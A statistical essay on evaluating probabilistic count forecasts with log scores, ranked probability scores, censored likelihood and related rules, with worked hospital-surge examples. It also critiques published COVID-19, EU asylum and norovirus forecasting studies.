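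Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2015) provide a more formal diagnostic, $\hat k$, in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*. It measures how heavy the upper tail of the averaged values is, and a high value means that a few draws may dominate the average. They developed it for weighted averages but say it is useful for any estimate based on random draws.

The method in Stan's guide avoids refitting a model at every forecast origin. It reweights the existing draws as new data arrive and refits only when $\hat k$ exceeds 0.7. In the Lake Huron example, this took two fits instead of 78. The total log predictive density for one-step forecasts was −92.44, close to the exact −92.31. For four-step forecasts it was −409.08 instead of −405.52, an error of about 3.6 nats, which could decide a close comparison.

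More draws will help if the problem is mild. For the count of 60, reducing the relative standard error to 10 per cent would take about 10 million draws. Agrawal and Domke's 2024 version instead proposes *importance sampling*, which takes more draws from the region that contributes most to the probability and weights each draw to correct for this. In the surge example, the ideal choice is to draw the Poisson mean from its distribution given that the count was 60. Each weighted draw then equals the true probability exactly, so one draw is enough. Using the observed count here does not break the rule against later data, because it changes only how the probability is calculated, not the forecast.

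### What to do with failed cells

If the software uses a reliable probability function, underflow happens only when a model gives the outcome almost no probability. Dropping the cells that underflow therefore makes that model look better than it is, as leaving out the surge week did in the ten-week example.

Suppose the rival gains 0.5 nats in each of 33 weeks, and the remaining week is the one with 15,000 patients. The true total is 16.5 − 1,050.05 = −1,033.6. If the analyst drops the failed week for both models, the total becomes +16.5 and the rival appears better.

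Software can drop cells without the analyst noticing. In R, the option `na.rm = TRUE` makes a sum skip both missing values and "not a number". Stan's guide uses it harmlessly to skip the first 20 years, which have no forecasts. If probabilities underflow, the same option would drop every cell in which this happened to both models. It would keep infinite ratios, and a single one would still make the total infinite.

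The best response is to recompute the failed cells on the log scale. If that is impossible, perhaps because only the stored probabilities are available, a bound may be enough. A probability that became zero in double precision has a logarithm below −744. The benchmark's log score is −37.65, so the log ratio for the failed week must be below −706 and the total below −689. The benchmark is therefore clearly ahead, although the exact margin is unknown.

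A zero from 1,000 simulated counts gives a much weaker bound. If the benchmark's log score that week were −3, the rival's ratio would probably be below −2.8, and its total could be anything below +13.7, so the comparison is unresolved until someone estimates the missing probability properly. If both models' probabilities underflowed and neither can be recomputed, even the sign of that week's ratio is unknown.

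Besides the number, units and dates of the failed cells, the results should include which model failed and for which of the three reasons. A total over the remaining cells can accompany the bound but should not replace it. On a chart, an arrow at the edge is better than a gap because it shows the direction of the missing value. If a model truly gives the observed count zero probability, the cell keeps its score of minus infinity, because replacing the zero with a small positive number would set a minimum score and change the rule used to compare the models.

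## Should one badly missed count decide the comparison?

The log score has no lower limit, so a model can lose a comparison because of a single count to which it gave almost no probability. In the surge example, a Poisson benchmark and a negative binomial model both have mean 10. After nine weeks with 12 patients and one with 25, the negative binomial model is 0.42 nats ahead. If the surge week brings 60 patients instead, the lead is 39.6 nats, and the benchmark would need about 80 more weeks with 12 patients to catch up. With counts in the thousands, one week can outweigh many hundreds of others.

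### Selten's objection and a hospital with 20 beds

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, objected to this extreme sensitivity to small probabilities and preferred the *quadratic score*. For counts it is

$$2p(y) - \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} p(k)^2.$$

The quadratic score is strictly proper, and because it always lies between −1 and 1, no single week can contribute more than 2 to the difference between two models' total scores.

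The usual reply is that a forecaster who called an event nearly impossible should be penalised when it happens. To test this, suppose a hospital has 20 beds. Keeping a reserve ward ready costs 1 unit a week, and a week with more than 20 patients costs 30 units if the ward is not ready. Preparing is worthwhile when the chance of more than 20 patients is above 1/30, or 3.3 per cent. That chance is 0.16 per cent under the benchmark and 4.6 per cent under the rival, so officials prepare every week if they trust the rival and never if they trust the benchmark. The table gives ten-week totals when the first nine weeks have 12 patients each.

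| Patients in the tenth week | Total LPDR | Rival's lead, quadratic score | Cost of trusting the benchmark | Cost of trusting the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −4.96 | −0.40 | 0 | 10 |
| 25 | +0.42 | −0.32 | 30 | 10 |
| 60 | +39.6 | −0.33 | 30 | 10 |

In all three rows, the LPDR favours the forecast that leads to smaller losses when relied on. The quadratic score favours the benchmark even when relying on it leads to losses three times as large, so in this example the reply to Selten is right that a missed surge should count heavily.

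It does not justify an unlimited penalty, though. The hospital loses the same 30 units whether 25 or 60 patients arrive, but the log ratio for the surge week is 4.9 with 25 patients and 44 with 60. Even if every patient without a bed added to the loss, the total would depend on the number of patients, not on how small a probability the forecast gave to that number.

A result by Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery present, explains where the extra penalty comes from. Each user deciding whether to prepare for an event has a cost–loss ratio $c$, the cost of preparing divided by the loss it prevents. For yes-or-no events, the standard proper scores add up the losses of users with different ratios. The quadratic score weights all ratios equally, while the log score gives ratio $c$ the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. If a forecaster lowers the chance of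 an event from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million and the event then happens, the extra penalty is 6.9 nats. All of it comes from users whose ratios lie between those two chances, because they would prepare under the first forecast but not the second. A hospital with a ratio of 1/30 is not one of them, but someone guarding against a catastrophe may be.

Betting gives another reason to accept the unlimited penalty. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* interprets the exponential of the difference in mean log score as an estimate of the geometric average return on bets placed according to the forecasts. A gambler who bets nothing on the outcome that occurs loses the whole stake.

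The penalty is also reasonable if the aim is to find out which model describes the data better. A Poisson distribution with mean 10 gives 60 patients a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-27}$, so one such week is enough to reject it. The exception is a count that is wrong, perhaps because of a typing error or a backlog of old admissions, so it is worth checking the data behind the largest ratios and reporting how much of the total comes from the largest one.

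The quadratic score also has a weakness, which Bickel (2007) uses to defend the log score in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. With more than two possible outcomes, one forecaster can give the true outcome more probability than another does and still score lower. Suppose the ward turns out to be empty. One forecaster gave 0 patients a probability of 0.40 and 1 patient 0.60, for a quadratic score of 0.28. Another gave 0 patients 0.36 and 1 and 2 patients 0.32 each, for a score of 0.39. The second forecaster scores higher because they spread the remaining probability more evenly over counts that did not occur.

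Bickel also describes a property Selten relied on, that the expected loss from using forecast $P$ when $Q$ is true should equal the loss from using $Q$ when $P$ is true. Only the quadratic score has this symmetry. The log score penalises forecasts that are too narrow more than those that are too wide. For a hospital this asymmetry is often an advantage, because an unexpected overflow is usually worse than an idle ward.

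The choice of score may matter little when no outcome is extreme. Bickel studied Stanford exams in which 1,030 students over five years assigned probabilities to four possible answers to each question. The rankings of total marks under the two scores had a correlation of 0.991, although the correlation for single questions was as low as 0.906. Count forecasts have many more possible outcomes and much longer tails, so the two scores can disagree more.

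### Near misses

The other common objection is that the log score ignores how close the forecast came. It uses only the probability of the count that occurred, and for a proper score this property forces the logarithmic form. The *ranked probability score* (RPS) also takes distance into account:

$$\text{RPS}(F, y) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \big(F(k) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le k\}\big)^2,$$

where $F(k)$ is the forecast probability of $k$ patients or fewer, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le k\}$ is 1 if the count $y$ was $k$ or fewer and 0 otherwise. Each term is a squared error for the yes-or-no question of whether the count is at most $k$. The RPS is a penalty, so lower is better. It is measured in patients, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum and the name becomes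 *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which many authors use for counts as well.

Suppose 5 patients are in hospital. Forecast A assigned a probability of 20 per cent to 5 patients and 80 per cent to none. Forecast B assigned 10 per cent to 5 patients and 45 per cent each to 4 and 6. A gave the outcome twice the probability that B did, so its log ratio against B is +0.69. But A's cumulative probability was 0.8 at every count from 0 to 4, so its RPS is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. B's cumulative probability was off by 0.45 at 4 and at 5, so its RPS is 2 × 0.2025 = 0.405. B would have been more useful for staffing the ward because all its probability was within one patient of the outcome.

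*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* gives a more realistic case, with two negative binomial forecasts of hospital bed need. The first has mean 60 and size 4, and the second has mean 80 and size 10. The count is 190. The first forecast has the better log score by 0.32 nats because its tail is heavier. The second has the better *weighted interval score*, a penalty that approximates the RPS from a set of prediction intervals. The second forecast's penalty is 88.9, and the first's is 105.3 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*).

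Which forecast was more useful depends on the decision. If a missing bed costs 19 times as much as an idle one, the best number of beds is the forecast's 95 per cent quantile, which is 118 for the first forecast and 128 for the second. With 190 patients, the hospital is short by 72 beds using the first forecast and 62 using the second, so the second reduces the cost by 14 per cent. But for an authority deciding whether to plan for 190 or more patients, the first forecast gave nearly twice the chance of that happening, though both chances were tiny, at 0.17 per cent and 0.09 per cent.

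Bernardo defended ignoring distance, arguing that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to the truth. Gneiting and Raftery reply that this is debatable and that distance seems especially important when a forecast has several peaks. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* cites Winkler's compromise of using local scores for inference and distance-sensitive scores for many decisions.

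The RPS can penalise narrow forecasts too little. Over the ten weeks with one surge to 25 patients, the Poisson benchmark scores better by a total of 3.4 patients, although relying on it cost the hospital three times as much. Both forecasts have mean 10, so their average distances from a very large count are equal. The rival therefore gains at most 1.23 patients in a surge week, however large the surge, but loses 0.50 in each week with 12 patients.

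The log score can also be better at identifying the right distribution from limited data. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, drew 1,000 outcomes from normal distributions and compared four kinds of fitted forecast. The log score ranked the fitted normal first, while the CRPS ranked the log-normal first. A repeat with a million outcomes confirmed the log score's order. When 1,000 outcomes came from a skewed distribution, the log score again ranked the forecasts correctly, while the CRPS ranked even the true distribution third. The differences were small, and many remained insignificant even with a million outcomes. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend using several scores together.

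The log score and the CRPS often rank the same models highest but differ on models with thin tails. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* compared 26 models from the 2016/17 season of FluSight, the US influenza forecasting challenge. The same three models ranked highest on every score. Two other models did fairly well on the CRPS but exceptionally badly on the log score, because their forecasts were well centred but much too narrow.

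### A floor at −10

A common fix is to replace every log score below −10 with −10. FluSight did this, and *A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases* (Hosseini, Cohnstaedt and Scoglio, 2025) uses the same rule, taken from a West Nile virus challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

A score of −10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.000045. Below that level the score no longer depends on the forecast, so a forecaster can call such counts impossible without any penalty and move their probability to likelier ones. The truth then no longer has the best expected score, which makes the score improper and not just short of strictly proper. The incentive reaches slightly above the floor too. If a count has true probability $q$, calling it impossible changes the expected score by about

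$$q(-10 - \ln q) + q.$$

The first term is the change when that count occurs, and the second is the gain from moving its probability to other counts. The sum is positive whenever $\ln q < -9$, that is, when $q$ is below about 0.00012.

The temptation is usually weak. If the negative binomial rival were the true distribution, its forecaster would gain about 0.0002 nats a week by doing this. The floor does more harm by hiding differences between bad forecasts. In the week with 60 patients, the rival scores −16.5 and the benchmark −60.5. The floor raises both scores to −10, which changes the ten-week total from +39.6 to −4.46 and so favours the benchmark, the model that missed the surge.

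If the floor applies to individual counts, it also causes a problem for large units. When a roughly normal forecast has a standard deviation above about 8,800, even its most likely count has a probability below 0.000045, so the forecast scores −10 however good it is.

### Bins and neighbouring bins

Grouping counts into bins makes very small probabilities less common. The score is the logarithm of the total probability the forecast gives to the bin that contains the outcome. Hosseini and colleagues gave zero its own bin, then used bins of five cases up to 50 and bins of about 50 cases up to 250, although the printed limits put a count of 50 in two bins. Because they forecast cumulative cases, they moved the bins up each week by the number of cases already reported.

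Without a floor, a binned log score is strictly proper for the bin probabilities, but it ignores differences between counts in the same bin. It also treats distance arbitrarily. A forecast certain of 11 new cases gets a perfect score if 15 occur, because both counts are in the bin from 11 to 15. If 10 occur, it scores minus infinity, or −10 with the floor.

FluSight tried to soften these boundaries by counting the neighbouring bins as well. Its main target was the percentage of outpatient visits due to influenza-like illness, in bins of 0.1 percentage points. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* describes a score that added the probabilities of one bin on each side. Later seasons used five on each side for the percentages and one week on each side for the timing of the season. With $d$ neighbours on each side, the *multibin score* is

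$$\ln \sum_{i=-d}^{d} p(y+i).$$

Its supporters wanted to reward accuracy that mattered in practice, and a score that later corrections to the data would not change much.

Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, proved that this score is improper. Let $\tilde p(y)$ be the average probability of the $2d+1$ bins around $y$, which gives a blurred version of the forecast. (Empty bins at both ends ensure that the blurred probabilities still add up to one.) The multibin score is then

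$$\ln \tilde p(y) + \ln(2d+1),$$

the ordinary log score of the blurred forecast plus a constant. Since the log score is proper, the best strategy is to make the blurred forecast match one's true beliefs. The forecast one submits must therefore be sharper than those beliefs.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the influenza peak is equally likely in weeks 3, 4 and 5. If the score includes one neighbouring week on each side, the honest forecast has an expected score of −0.27. A forecast that is certain of week 4 scores 0, the maximum, in all three cases.

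Bracher applied this strategy to real forecasts by the Los Alamos National Laboratory for the 2016/17 season. This improved the average score for all seven targets. For the percentage one week ahead, the average rose from −0.30 to −0.19, even though the altered distributions consisted of spikes with gaps between them and would have been little use to health officials. Bracher strongly doubts that any team cheated, but a team could get the same result unintentionally by tuning its model to the official score.

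According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the CDC challenge has scored only the bin containing the outcome since the 2019–20 season, still with the floor at −10. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* links this rule change to Bracher's work and the reply to it. The weighted interval score was already available as a proper alternative with similar tolerance, and it agreed very closely with the multibin score among the 26 models from 2016/17.

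### Allowing for surprises in the forecast

Forecasters who fear an enormous penalty can change the forecast instead of the score. They can mix the main distribution $P$ with a small share $\varepsilon$ of a distribution $H$ that has a much heavier tail:

$$(1-\varepsilon)P(y) + \varepsilon H(y).$$

With the mixture, the log score cannot fall below $\ln \varepsilon + \ln H(y)$, and in ordinary weeks mixing lowers the score by at most about $\varepsilon$ nats.

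For example, the Poisson benchmark could give 1 per cent of its weight to a negative binomial with mean 10 and size 1. This lowers its log score by 0.007 in a week with 12 patients, but raises it from −60.5 to −12.7 in a week with 60, above the rival's −16.5. Over nine ordinary weeks and the week with 60, the total LPDR changes from +39.6 to −8.1.

The ordinary log score stays proper because the mixture is part of the forecast. The forecaster is claiming that the main model will fail in about one week in 100, and including that possibility slightly worsens their score in the weeks when it does not fail. The forecaster must choose $\varepsilon$ and $H$ before seeing the test data. If an analyst instead adds the same heavy tail to everyone's forecasts, a problem like the one Bracher found arises, since each forecaster could gain by submitting a distribution with thinner tails than they believe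 are right.

### Focusing on surges

Some users care mainly about large counts. Scoring only the weeks with a surge is improper, as explained earlier. Diks and co-authors proposed two proper alternatives in 2011, and Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen give their formulas. Let $u$ be the smallest count of interest. The *censored likelihood score* is

$$\begin{cases} \ln p(y) & \text{if } y \ge u, \\ \ln P(Y < u) & \text{if } y < u. \end{cases}$$

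All counts below $u$ become a single outcome, so a forecast still scores lower if it gives a high probability to a surge that doesn't happen. With 20 beds, $u$ is 21. In a week with 12 patients, the rival scores 0.046 nats lower than the benchmark because it gave a surge a higher probability. In the week with 25 patients, it scores the full 4.88 nats higher. The ten-week total is +4.47, compared with +0.42 for the ordinary LPDR.

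The *conditional likelihood score* ignores weeks with counts below $u$. For all other weeks it uses $\ln\big(p(y)/P(Y \ge u)\big)$, the log probability of the count given that a surge occurred. It is proper because it measures only the shape of the tail. But two forecasts with the same tail shape get the same score even if the probability of a surge is 5 per cent in one and one in a million in the other. A hospital deciding whether to prepare for a surge therefore needs the censored version. Both versions change the emphasis of the log score, but neither answers Selten's objection, because the penalty for a surprise still has no limit.

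### Scoring forecasts of conflict deaths

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition run by a research project on early warning of violence. Teams forecast monthly deaths in state-based armed conflict from July 2024 to June 2025, by country or by grid cell about 55 km wide. The counts were zero in 87 per cent of country-months and 99 per cent of cell-months. Thirteen teams made 24 contributions, each with 15 to 1,000 simulated counts per forecast. The organisers converted point forecasts into Poisson distributions but warned that these probably understate the uncertainty.

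*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) confirms that the entries and a set of benchmark models were scored with the CRPS, the log score (under the name "ignorance score") and an interval score. The CRPS was the main measure, and the log score used binned counts. This is sensible for forecasts made of simulated counts, because 1,000 simulations can easily miss an exact count by chance.

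With so many zeros, however, the CRPS barely separates good forecasts from bad ones. Suppose a cell has a 2 per cent chance of 10 deaths and otherwise has none. The expected CRPS is 0.196 for the true distribution and 0.200 for a forecast that is certain of no deaths. The expected log score is −0.098 for the true distribution, −0.184 for a forecast that puts the chance of 10 deaths at 0.01 per cent, and minus infinity for a forecast that is certain of no deaths.

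Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, ran into this problem with their entry, which combines many decision trees. It beat benchmarks based on past conflict on all three scores with very few exceptions, but by tiny margins. Their simulations suggested that such margins can reflect sizeable differences in forecast quality. When they ranked the models country by country, the benchmarks had an advantage in countries without violence, but the tree models clearly won when the comparison included only country-years with violence. That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because selecting cases by their outcome favours any model that predicts more violence. Selecting countries by their violence before the forecast, or using a censored score, would avoid this bias.

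### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

The RPS is measured in patients or deaths, so large units dominate its total. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse et al., 2023) proposes converting both the forecasts and the counts to logarithms before applying the CRPS or the weighted interval score. The resulting score is closer to a relative error and also reflects how well a model predicts an epidemic's growth rate. Converting to logarithms does not change the LPDR.

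With the usual transformation $\ln(y+1)$, the RPS becomes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \ln\frac{k+2}{k+1}\,\big(F(k) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le k\}\big)^2.$$

This is the ordinary RPS with a weight on each term. The weights do not depend on the outcome, so the score is still proper. They fall from 0.69 at $k = 0$ to 0.095 at $k = 9$ and 0.001 at $k = 999$. A point forecast of 10 when the count is 12 has a penalty of 0.17, and a forecast of 10,000 when the count is 12,000 has a penalty of 0.18. On the original scale the penalties are 2 and 2,000.

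Whether that is an improvement depends on what the forecasts are for. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* argues that predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than predicting 2 when 4 occur. Hegre and colleagues kept the original scale because the choice to add 1 before taking the logarithm is arbitrary and matters when most counts are zero. Adding 0.1 instead would raise the weight at $k = 0$ from 0.69 to 2.40. They also expected the original scale to reward models that move their forecasts slightly above zero.

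### Choosing a score

These scores can rank the same models differently, so the analyst should choose the main score before seeing the results. If a second score gives a different ranking, the analyst can usually tell from the cells with the largest differences whether the cause is a near miss, a thin tail or a few very large units.

| Purpose | Suitable score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which model better describes the counts | Log score, and so the LPDR | One wrong data point can decide the total |
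| Choosing how many beds to open, when cost grows with the shortfall | RPS on the original scale | Lenient about missed surges; large units dominate |
| Comparing relative errors across units of different size | RPS on a logarithmic scale | Depends on the constant added to zero counts |
| Warning of counts above a fixed capacity | Censored likelihood score | Needs enough surges in the test period |
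| Comparing forecasts published only as intervals | Weighted interval score | Little information about the extreme tails |

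## What has the ratio shown in comparisons of count forecasts?

Three recent studies have used log scores to compare models on many count series at once: COVID-19 patients in Japan and Korea, asylum applications in the European Union, and simulated cases of a stomach virus. In all three, the new model usually beats simpler ones. The studies use different benchmarks and add up different things, and only one measures the effect of chance, so their conclusions are not equally strong.

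### COVID-19 patients in Japan and Korea

*Clustering and Predicting Multiple Time Series Count Data* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the COVID-19 study, combined four models that all treat a region's count as Poisson. The drifting regression predicts the number of patients from recent infections, with coefficients that change over time. The smooth regression has fixed coefficients and adds a smooth curve over time. The lagged regression also uses the previous count. The fourth is the epidemic model whose scores sometimes underflowed.

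The new mixture model takes a weighted sum of the four forecasts and uses its exponential as the mean of a Poisson distribution. The weights can be negative and change over time, and all regions in a cluster share them. The model forms the clusters itself, on average about 12 for Japan's 47 prefectures. By the end of the test, Tokyo and Osaka were each in a cluster of their own. In a more restrictive variant, the regions in a cluster also share the underlying forecasts.

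The mixture model is the benchmark, so negative ratios favour it. Each total sums the ratios across all regions on one date, so each competing model has 34 weekly totals for the one-step-ahead forecasts in Japan. In this version of the study, the totals are negative in most weeks, but they appear only in a chart, without numerical values or standard errors.

The main exception is July 2022, when the simple models had positive ratios in the four prefectures that the study plots. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to forecasts that had been too high until rising counts briefly caught up with them. Suppose the counts in three successive weeks are 95, 120 and 170. A Poisson benchmark forecasts 100, 95 and 120, and a slower Poisson rival forecasts 120, 120 and 115. The log ratios are −2.7, +3.0 and −2.2. The ratio is positive in the second week only because the count rose to the rival's unchanged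 forecast of 120.

This explanation also fits the study's observation that the simple models tend to forecast too high while counts fall and too low while they rise, so their forecasts must cross the data near each turning point. A similar crossing should have occurred after the August peak, when falling counts met forecasts that had been too low, but the study mentions no period of positive ratios then. The crossing may have been too quick to show in weekly data.

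Most of the ratios probably reflect the width of the forecasts. The table gives the percentage of counts inside each model's 95 per cent prediction intervals.

| Model | Japan, 1 week ahead | Korea, 1 day | Korea, 3 days | Korea, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model (benchmark) | 53.3 | 90.7 | 71.7 | 64.6 |
| Restrictive variant | 35.2 | 27.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| Drifting regression | 15.7 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.4 |
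| Smooth regression | 12.2 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 16.8 |
| Lagged regression | 23.5 | 84.8 | 65.3 | 45.6 |
| Epidemic model | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

These percentages give a rough idea of how much each model lost because its forecasts were too narrow, assuming that the forecast errors are normal and centred on zero, and that their spread is underestimated by the same factor everywhere. For the lagged regression in Japan, only 23.5 per cent of counts fall inside the intervals, so the true standard deviation would be 6.6 times the forecast's. The earlier formula for a wrong variance then gives a loss of about 19 nats per count. The same calculation gives about 2 nats for the mixture model.

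For the epidemic model it gives nearly 1,000 nats per count, which is enough to make a probability underflow in double precision. That would explain why this model's curves have the most gaps. Computing the scores in logs would probably have filled the gaps. They also make the national totals harder to interpret, because the study does not explain what happens to a week's total when one prefecture's ratio is missing.

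The mixture model's intervals missed nearly half of the Japanese counts. By the same rough calculation, a forecast with the same centre and the right spread would score about 100 nats a week higher across the 47 prefectures.

The simple models' low coverage makes their negative ratios hard to interpret. All four are Poisson models whose forecasts are far too narrow, so almost any method that widened them sensibly would have scored better. Adding a negative binomial forecast centred on last week's count to the comparison would have helped show how much the mixture model gained from combining forecasts and how much it gained just from being wider.

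Kobayashi and colleagues fitted a separate mixture model for each forecast horizon to the daily counts of people isolated with COVID-19 in Korea. The lagged regression and the mixture model had similar total LPDRs one day ahead. At three and seven days ahead, the simple models' totals were below zero most of the time.

At three days, however, the lagged regression had a slightly lower total absolute error than the mixture model, but its intervals contained fewer of the counts. In the rough calculation, the mixture model's advantage from spread was 0.1 nats per count one day ahead, 0.4 at three days and 2.6 at seven, which matches the pattern in the ratios.

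The appendix describes how to sample the weights, but neither it nor the main text explains how Kobayashi and colleagues computed the predictive probabilities. To make sampling easier, they replaced the mixture model's Poisson distribution with a negative binomial of size 1,000, and a reader cannot tell which of the two produced the published ratios. The distributions are almost identical for small counts, but the choice could matter for large prefectures. If the mean is 4,000 and the count is 4,400, the Poisson log score is −24.5 and the negative binomial's is −9.7, although averaging over uncertain weights would reduce this gap.

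### Asylum applications in the European Union

*Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (Zens and Bijak, 2026) uses a simple benchmark and reports results for every country. The data are monthly asylum applications in the 27 EU member states from January 2008 to February 2026. Zens and Bijak fitted each model to 113 months of data, forecast up to six months ahead, then moved the window forward one month and repeated the process until they had 100 forecasts per country at each horizon.

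In the benchmark, each country's count is Poisson, and the logarithm of its expected value changes every month by a random normal step. The typical step size is constant, and countries do not affect one another. The other 56 models add one or both of two features. Large steps can be more common, either because the steps have heavy tails or because their variance changes over time. Countries can also share up to six factors, which represent events such as a war that raises applications in several countries at once.

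The reported gain is the rival model's log score minus the benchmark's, so positive values mean the rival model did better. The values appear to be averages per forecast, as with the other scores. Here are the best model's gains in several countries, with the median and mean for all 27 countries calculated from the published tables.

| Country | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
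| France | +1.414 | +1.462 | +1.320 |
| Greece | +1.338 | +1.573 | +1.151 |
| Spain | +1.325 | +1.788 | +1.305 |
| Denmark | +0.581 | +0.356 | +0.338 |
| Sweden | +0.374 | +0.416 | +0.410 |
| Germany | +0.074 | +0.144 | +0.154 |
| Bulgaria | +0.039 | +0.044 | +0.026 |
| Slovakia | +0.002 | +0.121 | +0.185 |
| Median of 27 countries | +0.185 | +0.196 | +0.171 |
| Mean of 27 countries | +0.326 | +0.351 | +0.302 |

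A gain of 0.185 means that the best model gave the typical outcome about 20 per cent more probability than the benchmark did. In France, the one-month gain corresponds to four times as much probability as the benchmark gave. France, Greece and Spain together account for 46 to 51 per cent of the gain summed over countries at every horizon.

One month may account for much of the French gain. France had at least 4,100 applications in about nine months out of ten, but its lowest monthly count was 175, presumably in spring 2020, when pandemic restrictions caused a sharp fall across the EU. If the benchmark's steps had a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale, a fall from the French median of 7,505 to 175 would be a step of 15 standard deviations. That step would lower the benchmark's total log predictive density by about 113 nats, or 1.13 nats per forecast over 100 forecasts.

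If one month contributed 113 nats and the other 99 contributed equal shares of the rest, the average of 1.41 would have a standard error of about 1.12. That average, the largest one-month gain in the study, would then not be statistically significant, even though a steady gain of 0.185 could be. Zens and Bijak give no standard errors or monthly scores, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

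How the probability is computed is especially important for a month like this. Zens and Bijak explain how they simulated future counts from 60,000 posterior draws, but not how they used the draws to compute the probability of the observed count. Probably none of those draws would include a step of 15 standard deviations, so the estimated probability for that month could be badly wrong.

The published gains are also somewhat too high because Zens and Bijak picked the best model for each country using the same 100 forecasts that they report. The benchmark was among the candidates, so the best gain could never be negative. Suppose the other 56 models were all as good as the benchmark, with independent results and a standard deviation of 0.3 nats per forecast. The best of them would still show an average gain of about 0.07 nats. Bulgaria, Croatia, Lithuania and Slovakia have smaller one-month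 gains than that. The models' results are correlated, which reduces this effect. Choosing each country's model on the first 50 forecasts and scoring it on the last 50 would remove the problem.

The selected models give stronger evidence for changing variance than for common factors. Only 19 of the 57 candidates let the variance of a country's own steps change over time, so random choice would select such a model for 9 of the 27 countries on average. For forecasts one month ahead, such a model had the best log score in 26 countries, which is strong evidence that calm and turbulent periods need forecasts of different width.

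The scores give little evidence that common factors improve the forecasts. Zens and Bijak point out that their other three scores selected a model with at least one factor in 26 or 27 countries, but 54 of the 57 candidates have factors, so random choice would give about the same number. Under the log score, models with factors won in 25 countries at one month ahead, 22 at three months and 16 at six. All these scores are calculated separately for each country, so a model gains nothing by predicting that several countries will have surges together. A joint score might have shown more benefit from the factors.

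The benchmark's prior for the variance of the steps also favours large values, and 113 months of data do not fully correct this. If a country's true steps have a standard deviation of 0.15, the prior raises the estimate to about 0.22, which lowers the benchmark's log predictive density by roughly 0.11 nats per forecast. The models with changing variance use different priors, so some of their advantage in quiet countries may come from the benchmark's prior rather than from real changes in variance.

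### When upper-tail scores disagree

Zens and Bijak also scored the upper tail of the forecast, which matters most for reception capacity. For the 95th percentile, they applied a penalty of 0.95 for each application by which the actual count exceeded the forecast percentile and 0.05 for each application by which it fell short. Their broader upper-tail score extends this approach to percentiles from the 90th to the 99.9th. In forecasts one month ahead, the best models reduced this broader score by 23 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the ranked probability score.

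The same model was best on both the log score and this upper-tail score in only five of the 27 countries: Bulgaria, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Slovenia. The gains can also differ greatly in size.

| Country, 1 month ahead | Log score gain | Reduction in upper-tail penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | +0.581 | 5.3% |
| Finland | +0.345 | 2.7% |
| Malta | +0.203 | 47.4% |
| Germany | +0.074 | 18.6% |

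A sudden fall in applications could produce the Danish and Finnish pattern. The log score heavily penalises a model that gave the low count almost no probability, while the upper-tail score adds only a small penalty for each unused place. A Finnish agency that wanted to avoid running out of beds would gain little from the model with the best log score, so the upper-tail results would be a better guide.

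The French gains are large on both scores, with a 61.6 per cent reduction in the upper-tail penalty. Zens and Bijak suggest that in countries like this the benchmark understates or otherwise misrepresents the risk of large inflows. In France, the benchmark may have overstated that risk. If the collapse in French applications came in April 2020, it stayed in the training window for the remaining 65 one-month forecasts. A single change of that size would raise the estimated standard deviation from 0.25 to about 0.43. With 10,000 applications in the current month, the 95th percentile of the next month's forecast would rise from about 15,100 to 20,400. A model with changing variance can treat the collapse as a temporary disturbance and return to narrower forecasts.

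The models chosen by the ranked probability score gave good intervals one month ahead, when on average 94.8 per cent of counts fell below the forecast 95th percentile. Six months ahead, their forecasts were too wide, with 95.0 per cent of counts below the 90th percentile. Zens and Bijak did not publish the same check for the benchmark, which would have shown directly whether its forecasts were too wide or too narrow.

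### Simulated cases of norovirus

Moran and colleagues used simulations to find out when variation in how infectious people are affects forecasts. In a simulation, the true model is known and the analyst can produce as many test sets as needed. In their "full" model, each infected person has a random infectiousness. The "reduced" model, an existing one by Meyer and Held, omits this variation. The "naive" model has only a seasonal pattern, with no transmission from earlier cases.

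Moran and colleagues generated all the data from the full model, using settings that imitate norovirus cases in Berlin. They varied how much infectiousness differs between people and how overdispersed the counts are after allowing for infectiousness. Each took four values, which gave 16 scenarios. For each scenario they generated 200 data sets, fitted the models to 208 weeks of data and forecast the next 52 weeks from a single origin.

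Each log score covers the 72 combinations of 12 districts and six age groups jointly. The result for each horizon is the full model's score minus the reduced model's, averaged over the 200 data sets, with a 95 per cent interval. Positive values favour the full model.

When infectiousness hardly varied, the two models forecast about equally well, even many weeks ahead. The full model's advantage grew with the variation in infectiousness and shrank as the other source of overdispersion increased. In the scenario with the most variation in infectiousness and the least other overdispersion, the full model assigned the true outcome 3.6 to 13.2 times as much probability as the other model did.

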